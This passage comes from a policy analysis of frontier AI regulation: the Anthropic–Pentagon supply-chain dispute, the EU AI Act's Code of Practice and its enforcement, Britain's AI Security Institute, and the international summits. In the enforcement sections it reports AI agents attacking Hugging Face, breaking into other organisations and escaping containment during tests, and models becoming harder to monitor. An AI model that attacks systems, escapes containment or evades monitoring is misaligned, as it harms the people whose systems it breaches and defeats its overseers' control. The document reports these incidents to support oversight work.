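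The timing does not show whether the measures were retaliation or a response to the failed negotiation, because Amodei's final refusal was itself public. The breadth of the measures is better evidence. A failed negotiation can explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop too, or why a defence contractor could not use Claude for unrelated work. Anthropic's retaliation claim is therefore much stronger against the wider ban than against the Pentagon's decision about its own systems.

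The D.C. Circuit ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin ruled against the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott. Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit ruling because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. At the May hearing she had called it "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

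On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described different threats. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse said it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

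### What procurement can and cannot do

A government can quickly set terms for what it buys without passing a law. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth applied the "any lawful use" requirement to every new Pentagon contract for AI. Another official could use the same power to require safety tests, incident reports or an outside audit. A state can do this too, and the dormant Commerce Clause largely does not restrict it when it acts as a buyer instead of a regulator.

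But the power mostly ends with the contract. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but they disagreed over the penalties it added. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, observes that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used security statute instead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs for Anthropic from former military leaders, employees of OpenAI and Google, and technology trade groups. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) argued that officials may not use a national security label as a weapon in a commercial dispute. TechNet had opposed Illinois's audits, so it was not defending Anthropic's views on regulation.

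### Who should limit military use

The Pentagon held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) wrote that a company may decline government business but should not enter military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His group filed the only brief supporting the government in Washington. The argument has force because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. The Pentagon said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called in real time, which would work poorly in combat.

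Anthropic answered that a supplier knows where its product fails and can refuse to sell it for those purposes. The buyer remains free to go elsewhere. Such limits are normal in contracts, and the Pentagon had accepted these for two years. They are also a weak safeguard. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits technically. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

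Congress could set limits that apply to every supplier and survive a change of defence secretary. Such limits matter more under an "all lawful uses" clause, because what the clause permits depends on what the law forbids. If Congress banned bulk AI surveillance of Americans, the Pentagon could keep the clause and Anthropic would have one of its two limits. A statute would be slower to adjust as the technology improved, and military leaders would resist rules on weapons that rivals do not follow. Still, of these options, only a statute would have democratic authority and not depend on one company's willingness to lose a customer. A supplier's own limits are most useful while Congress has not acted.

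### Drafting a measure that can survive

These cases suggest specific choices for anyone writing a frontier safety bill. The clauses below are invented.

| Riskier text | Safer text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the dangers AI poses to society." | "Describe the tests you run, and the results that trigger a safeguard." | Asks for facts about the company's own conduct |
| "AI may cause serious harm." | Findings that cite documented incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face | *NIFLA* requires more than a hypothetical harm |
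| "Cease training the model anywhere." | "Cease training in this state, and cease offering the model to its residents." | Keeps the order tied to the state |
| "The agency may order a shutdown." | "The agency must make written findings, explain why milder steps would fail, and hold a hearing within ten days." | Reduces the risk of a due process challenge |
| No clause on partial invalidity | "If a court strikes down one duty, the others remain." | Protects the rest of the law if one report fails |

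The safer wording has drawbacks. A developer could avoid the third clause by moving its training elsewhere, and the fourth slows the agency during an emergency by giving its staff more work. A drafter can reduce that delay by letting the agency act first when danger is imminent and hold the hearing afterwards.

Once a law exists, officials also have to follow its procedure. Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation on a Friday, and his department wrote the supporting memorandum the following Monday. Lin treated this sequence and Hegseth's post about the company's "arrogance" as evidence that the decision came before the reasons. An agency head who wants a shutdown order to survive in court should finish the findings before announcing it and keep opinions about the company out of the announcement.

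## The European Union's binding law and negotiated code

The European Union already has a single binding law on frontier models, which takes precedence over the laws of its 27 member states. Congress is still arguing about such a law. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, states developers' duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. The developers it would govern took part in drafting the code, but they must meet the Act's duties whether or not they follow it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office. By 6 December the office had demanded information from dozens of companies but had not opened a formal investigation, fined a frontier developer or taken a model off the market.

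### What the statute requires

The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold that are just as capable. Unlike California's agencies, it can change the threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

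Developers of these models have to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The law has no revenue test, so a small company that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

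A breach can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million.

### How the code was negotiated

Legislators left the AI Office to organise a code that would turn these duties into specific steps. They also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by August 2025. That gave companies a reason to stay in the talks, because a boycott might have left them with rules they had no part in writing.

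The AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly from universities and research institutes, to write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, who led the work on technical safeguards, and Marta Ziosi, later a co-author of *Trust but Verify*. According to Hill, nearly 1,000 participants took part. Among them were AI developers, companies that build products on their models, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and groups that monitor lobbying criticised this as privileged access.

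| Version | Date | Main change to the safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Turned the outline into more specific commitments |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Cut the compulsory list to four risks and made others, such as discrimination, optional |
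| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Cut 16 safety commitments to 10, but made developers look for risks beyond the four |

Companies wanted a shorter and narrower text. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft requirements unworkable, and Kent Walker, his counterpart at Google, called the code a step in the wrong direction. Google particularly disliked compulsory outside testing. The chairs kept the testing requirement but added exceptions.

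Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act pushed from the other side, protesting that the third draft made it optional to assess threats to fundamental rights and democracy. The final text partly met their objection by requiring developers to consider such threats when they look for further risks. The published drafts show what changed but not which private conversations led to the changes, so nobody can say precisely how much influence each side had. The code came out more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May.

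### From finding a risk to releasing a model

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each developer first writes a safety framework, as in California, and then follows it for each model:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. The developer must also search for others.
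2. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates its likelihood and severity. Independent evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.
3. **Compare the results with a limit set in advance.** The developer divides each risk into measurable tiers, usually by what the model can do, and says which are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in the tests.
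4. **Decide whether to proceed.** If any risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then repeat the assessment.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** A model report explains the tests, the safeguards and the decision, normally before release.

Suppose a developer decides that a model may give a novice no more than minor help with a biological weapon. A new model tests just under that limit, but the tests are imprecise, and the safety margin for this puts the model over. The developer adds filters and tests again. It can then release the model, but only if testers can't easily get round the filters.

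SB 53 has no equivalent of the fourth step. Developers choose their own limits under both laws, but in Europe a regulator receives their reasoning and can dispute it. The public may learn less in Europe than in California, because the code requires developers to publish summaries only when that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

To establish who inside a company is answerable for risk, the code also requires companies to assign four roles, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking independently that the controls work. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

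The statute's "without undue delay" becomes a set of deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

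If a company learns on 3 March that its model helped to shut down a power grid, it must report by 5 March and send updates at least every four weeks. If it resolves the problem on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June. New York's 72-hour rule sets a shorter deadline for most incidents, but the European list includes security breaches in which nobody is hurt. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the attack on Hugging Face.

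### What signing changes, and who refused

The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code alone, even if the company has signed it. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. The Act also requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments when setting a fine. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

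A company that refuses to sign the code has to prove that its own methods are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare those methods with the code and explain the gaps, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The guidelines also warn that these companies may get more requests for information.

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic and France's Mistral also signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's use of AI.

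Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules overreach. xAI has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The code does prescribe some steps that are not in the Act, such as searching for outside evaluators. But a code that only repeated the Act would have given developers no guidance, and Meta remained free to propose another way to comply. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026 either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

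The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal, although a company does lose something by not signing.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If these fail, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose a fine, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

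The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. A company that ignores a first request gets a second, and can be fined if it ignores that one.

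By September the Commission sounded less patient. After OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude had broken into three other organisations during tests, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously linked this threat to specific incidents.

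Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In October the Office sent formal requests, with questions that a panel of independent scientists, appointed in June, had helped to write. The companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

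On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Four months is a short time for the AI Office to build a case against companies with excellent lawyers, and it has few people to do it. Stan (2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

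### The gap for research and testing

The Act's limited scope may matter more than the staffing. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both sets of break-ins happened during testing. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act could therefore fail to cover the incidents.

The Commission has some grounds for applying the Act to these incidents. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Under the Act's preamble, developers are also expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes onto the internet is operating in real-world conditions, although its developer did not intend to test it there. The Commission's case would be easier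 to make if the incidents had involved a model already on sale in Europe.

The preamble can help a court interpret the exemption but cannot delete it, so the Commission could lose. SB 53 is clearer because it expressly covers risks from models that a company uses only internally. The EU's law is stronger than California's, but it may start to apply too late in a model's development, after California's already applies. The EU could fix this by amending the Act, but that would reopen a text that many companies want to weaken.

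### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, shows what such a reopening can change. It delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applications, scores credit or helps with surgery. According to The National Law Review, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those are delays of 16 months and a year, respectively. The Omnibus also added a ban on apps that create non-consensual sexual images, in effect since December 2026.

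It did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and the AI Office gained its powers over those models on schedule six days later. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules. They got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems but no pause for frontier models.

One reason for the delay is that the high-risk duties depended on technical standards that the standards bodies had not finished, so companies could fairly say they did not know how to comply. Frontier developers, by contrast, already had a code, and most had signed it. This is a strong practical argument for negotiating the details early, since a law without them is easier to delay.

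### Did industry write its own rules?

The critics have a good deal of evidence. Developers had meetings that others did not, the compulsory list of risks became shorter, and companies still set their own limits. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

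The usual reply is that only developers know which tests work, how long an evaluation takes and what a safeguard costs in practice. Without their input, regulators might require a measurement that nobody can make, and the rule would then go unenforced or give companies a good reason to ask for a delay. The AI Office can also update a code as methods improve, without sending the Act back to Parliament.

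Both points can be true, because the drafters could need companies' knowledge without letting them decide what the code said. Independent chairs wrote the text, and the Commission and the member states had to judge it adequate, so the developers did not control it. The code also goes beyond what companies had promised in their own frameworks. It adds outside evaluators, reports to a regulator and an obligation to hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code was not simply an industry draft, though its complaints about scope do not show that the safety rules are strict enough.

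The separate workshops are harder to defend. Developers might speak more freely about security in private, but the chairs could have published a summary of what each company requested and whether the chairs accepted it. That would have taken little work and let outsiders judge how much influence the companies had. It matters more whether the code restrains companies or mostly records their decisions, and nobody can know that until the AI Office has to reject a signatory's own risk limit and does so.

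### What a European official can do that a state official cannot

| Power | European Commission | California officials in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, with fines for refusal | Receive the reports in SB 53, and seek more through an investigation or lawsuit |
| Test a model | Can require access | Cannot require access |
| Order new safeguards | Yes | Would need a court order |
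| Remove a model from the market | Yes, in 27 countries | No specific power |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation under SB 53 |
| Risk of preemption | None, since EU law prevails over national law | Congress can displace state law |

AB 1 would give California several of these powers but could not remove the threat of preemption. The American free-speech objection to compelled disclosure also has no close equivalent in EU law. Companies can still challenge the Commission's decisions in EU courts, which can cancel or change a fine.

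European officials are weaker in other ways. A member of the European Parliament cannot formally introduce a bill the way Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws. Voss complains that the Commission has neglected liability for AI, but Parliament can only press it to act. The EU process is also slow: the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on frontier models until more than five years later, while SB 53 took less than a year.

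Removing an American model would be lawful but politically difficult. European companies and public bodies use these models, and the US government already objects to the EU's rules. According to Uuk, The New York Times found in September that Commission leaders had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. The recall power is therefore most useful as a threat to make a company accept a smaller demand, such as better containment or access for evaluators.

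A state could copy the method even without the Commission's powers. Its legislature would pass a short list of binding duties, set a deadline for a negotiated code, and let an agency write the rules if the talks failed. New York's new office for frontier AI can already write disclosure rules, so it could try this on a small scale in 2027, for example with a code on how much detail a safety framework needs.

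## Britain and the international summits

The European Union wrote its law first and is still short of people to enforce it, whereas Britain has had a well-staffed public body for testing frontier models since 2023 but has no law on them. Labour promised such a law at the 2024 election, but on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for it. British ministers also started a series of international summits, which have produced declarations, scientific reports and company promises, but no binding limit on any developer.

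### Expertise without legal powers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that depend on very sensitive national security knowledge. Sunak thought it was too early to write laws for a technology nobody fully understood.

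The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. CAISI, its American counterpart, has a much smaller budget. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the November 2026 Budget added £500 million, split between testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

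AISI gets access to models by asking developers for it. Leading developers agreed in 2023 to let governments test new models before release, but little came of this for about a year. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1. AISI's staff check whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, how well it can hack, how easily users can get round its safeguards, and whether it could escape human control. Two OpenAI tools recently broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026).

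The institute publishes some of its research and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. In July the institute warned that a cyber test run on a small computing budget can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

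When Labour renamed the institute in February 2025, it dropped bias and free speech from the institute's work but kept loss of control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to secure US systems first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic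 To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The explanation given in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, is "Because they're American companies".

The Trump administration then reversed its request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October. Narayan told Parliament that day that ministers had worked with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access, and that its scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That can be most of the time between a model's completion and its launch.

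Parliament has also had trouble reaching the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme, in July 2024, but did not include a bill. That November, Kyle said a law the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent body. In 2025 the press reported that ministers were delaying legislation, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ministers then talked of a broader bill that would also settle the dispute over AI and copyright,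 and including copyright made the bill harder to finish.

Labour had the votes to pass AI rules, but according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. When Burnham took office in July, the Carnegie Endowment predicted that he would find it hard to balance domestic priorities against a worsening geopolitical environment.

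Burnham gave his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said that no country could deal with these challenges alone. He compared AISI to the four factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833, after earlier factory laws had achieved little because nobody could enforce them. The comparison is a good argument for building expertise but a weaker one for stopping there, because the 1833 Act also gave the inspectors the right to enter mills.

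The government's closest thing to AI safety legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. It would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers are considering whether the rules should also cover near misses and loss of control of AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Even with that change, most of the duties would fall on the likely victims of an AI incident rather than on the companies that build the models.

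Members of parliament have pushed for more. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a letter published by the UK Parliament asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British law, including weak protection for whistleblowers and no power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a release. It suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers cannot dismiss the report as opposition politics.

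On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point. He read from a letter in which AISI's staff warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they called this highly uncertain. The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, sets out four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene;
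- developers are open about risks and report incidents rapidly;
- independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, can check how developers manage risk;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third principle resembles the resident evaluators in California's AB 1. But Burnham offered the four principles as the start of an international conversation, not as a bill. It is meant to lead to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

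Reynolds explained why six days later, telling the BBC that Britain might lose access to frontier models if it took a legal step. The Financial Times reported that he thought compulsory testing before release would be counter-productive. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away, according to *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026). Constantin, citing The Guardian, adds that officials also fear AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator is created. The Labour MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

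Reynolds is more persuasive about the risk to AISI's pre-release access than about the risk that companies might stop selling their newest models in Britain. The EU has had binding duties since 2025 and the leading American developers still sell there, although Britain is a smaller market, so it isn't a perfect comparison. Companies lend AISI models before release as a favour, and there is a real danger that they might stop. But the events of September show that Britain can lose this access without passing any law.

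A narrow bill would be a low-risk way to test this fear. It could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to send AISI the incident reports it must already send to California or the EU. Companies would not have to share unreleased models, and Britain would hardly be acting alone. The campaign group ControlAI wants a much stricter system, in which developers would need a licence to proceed. Reynolds's objection is much stronger against that proposal.

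Burnham's business secretary does not want to make independent checks compulsory in Britain, which will also make it harder for Burnham when he asks other G20 members to accept them.

### What the summits asked for and obtained

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Sunak wanted governments to agree that frontier AI posed serious risks and to study them together. He invited China over the objections of some in his party. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but it led to the scientific review that Bengio chairs, which has appeared every year since 2024, and it made testing institutes popular. Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, often with British help.

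At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Britain and South Korea asked companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen did, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, to set in advance the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

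That last promise is stricter than anything in SB 53. Most of the leading American developers published a framework by the deadline, but xAI had only a draft and some other signatories had nothing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it had kept them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

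The Seoul commitments did more than most AI diplomacy because they made publishing safety frameworks a familiar practice among AI companies, which legislators could later require, as California did with SB 53.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, France shifted the focus from safety to investment, the environment and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement calling for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain declined, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The summit launched a $400 million foundation for public-interest AI but placed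 no new demands on frontier developers.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India, speaking for many poorer countries, wanted wider access to computing, data and the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Several companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Testing in more languages has some value for safety, since safeguards often work less well in languages that developers test less. The United States could sign mainly because the declaration was voluntary and committed its signatories to so little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

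Diplomats got their most specific safety promises when they dealt with a small group of companies on one subject. As the summits took in more countries and subjects, the agreements drew more signatures but became less precise.

### The United Nations and the call for red lines

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and produces a yearly summary of the evidence but does not recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

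The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Although small states can evidently create a UN body over American opposition, they cannot make an American company cooperate with it. The panel overlaps with Bengio's review but has the advantage that nearly every government had a say in creating it, including the many that Sunak did not invite to Bletchley.

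In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree international red lines by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that no government or company may permit. The signatories left governments to choose the red lines but gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission. About three weeks before the end-of-2026 deadline, governments had not agreed any red lines, and Burnham was only starting to seek support for his principles.

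His principles are not red lines in this sense. Unlike a ban on a model copying itself onto outside computers, "Humans must always retain control" does not specify which act would breach it. Specific bans are harder to negotiate because a government that signs one can later be shown to have broken it.

Some campaigners want Britain to seek a single, much broader red line that would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged Britain to lead talks on a ban lasting for the foreseeable future, and PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* made the same case after Burnham took office. The main obstacle is checking compliance, because a government that suspects its rival of cheating has little reason to hold back. Narayan's promise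 in October to explore British hardware for verifying claims about AI development could therefore matter more to such a treaty than another declaration. The Commons committee is collecting evidence on a global safety convention that Britain might seek in 2027.

### What the main powers want

The United States under Trump treats global rules as a threat to its companies and as an opening for Chinese influence. It would rather sell American AI to allies and decide case by case who gets the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was already dictating which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

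China argues that every country has an equal right to develop AI, that the UN should lead on its governance, and that export controls and exclusive clubs hold others back. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. China's position appeals to governments that want cheap models and training more than safety tests. It also serves China's own interests, since American chip controls are meant to slow the country down.

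The European Union already has a binding law and would like others to adopt similar rules, partly so that its companies' competitors face the same burden.

Middle powers take different approaches to AI. India prioritizes access and development. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that like-minded democracies should cooperate on AI so that they do not have to choose between great powers and giant technology companies. Britain offers expertise and a place to meet.

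No limit on frontier development will hold for long unless the United States and China both accept it. President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrow and required no inspections, and neither government wanted to give AI control of that decision.

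The two governments had not agreed on any binding limits on frontier models by early December 2026. Reynolds told the BBC that much of the race was about competition between them. The same week, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for testing before release to become the norm. Britain's G20 presidency at least brings both countries to the same talks, but the G20 works by consensus, so either can block the Manchester Compact or reduce it to generalities.

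### A minister with no frontier developer

Britain has more to bargain with than most countries because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, though its parent company is American. A hypothetical country outside the EU with 15 million people, a dozen AI specialists and no frontier developer would have less to bargain with, but its digital minister would have four options.

| Option | Can she start alone? | What it depends on |
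|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Yes, on released models | Staff, computing and a partner; for unreleased models, also the developer and its home government |
| Shared incident reports | Partly | A domestic law or a company's consent, and protection for confidential material |
| Market access conditions | Yes, by law | The size of her market and how far her rules match other countries' |
| Treaty advocacy | Yes | Allies, and eventually the United States and China |

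**Joint testing** is the easiest. Her specialists can download Inspect for free and buy ordinary access to a released model, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Money is the constraint, because AISI warns that the most informative tests may be expensive. If a thorough cyber test costs £2 million and she has £500,000, she could run a cheap test that might miss the danger, or split the cost of a thorough one with three other countries. Early access to unreleased models is less dependable, because the White House can interrupt even Britain's.

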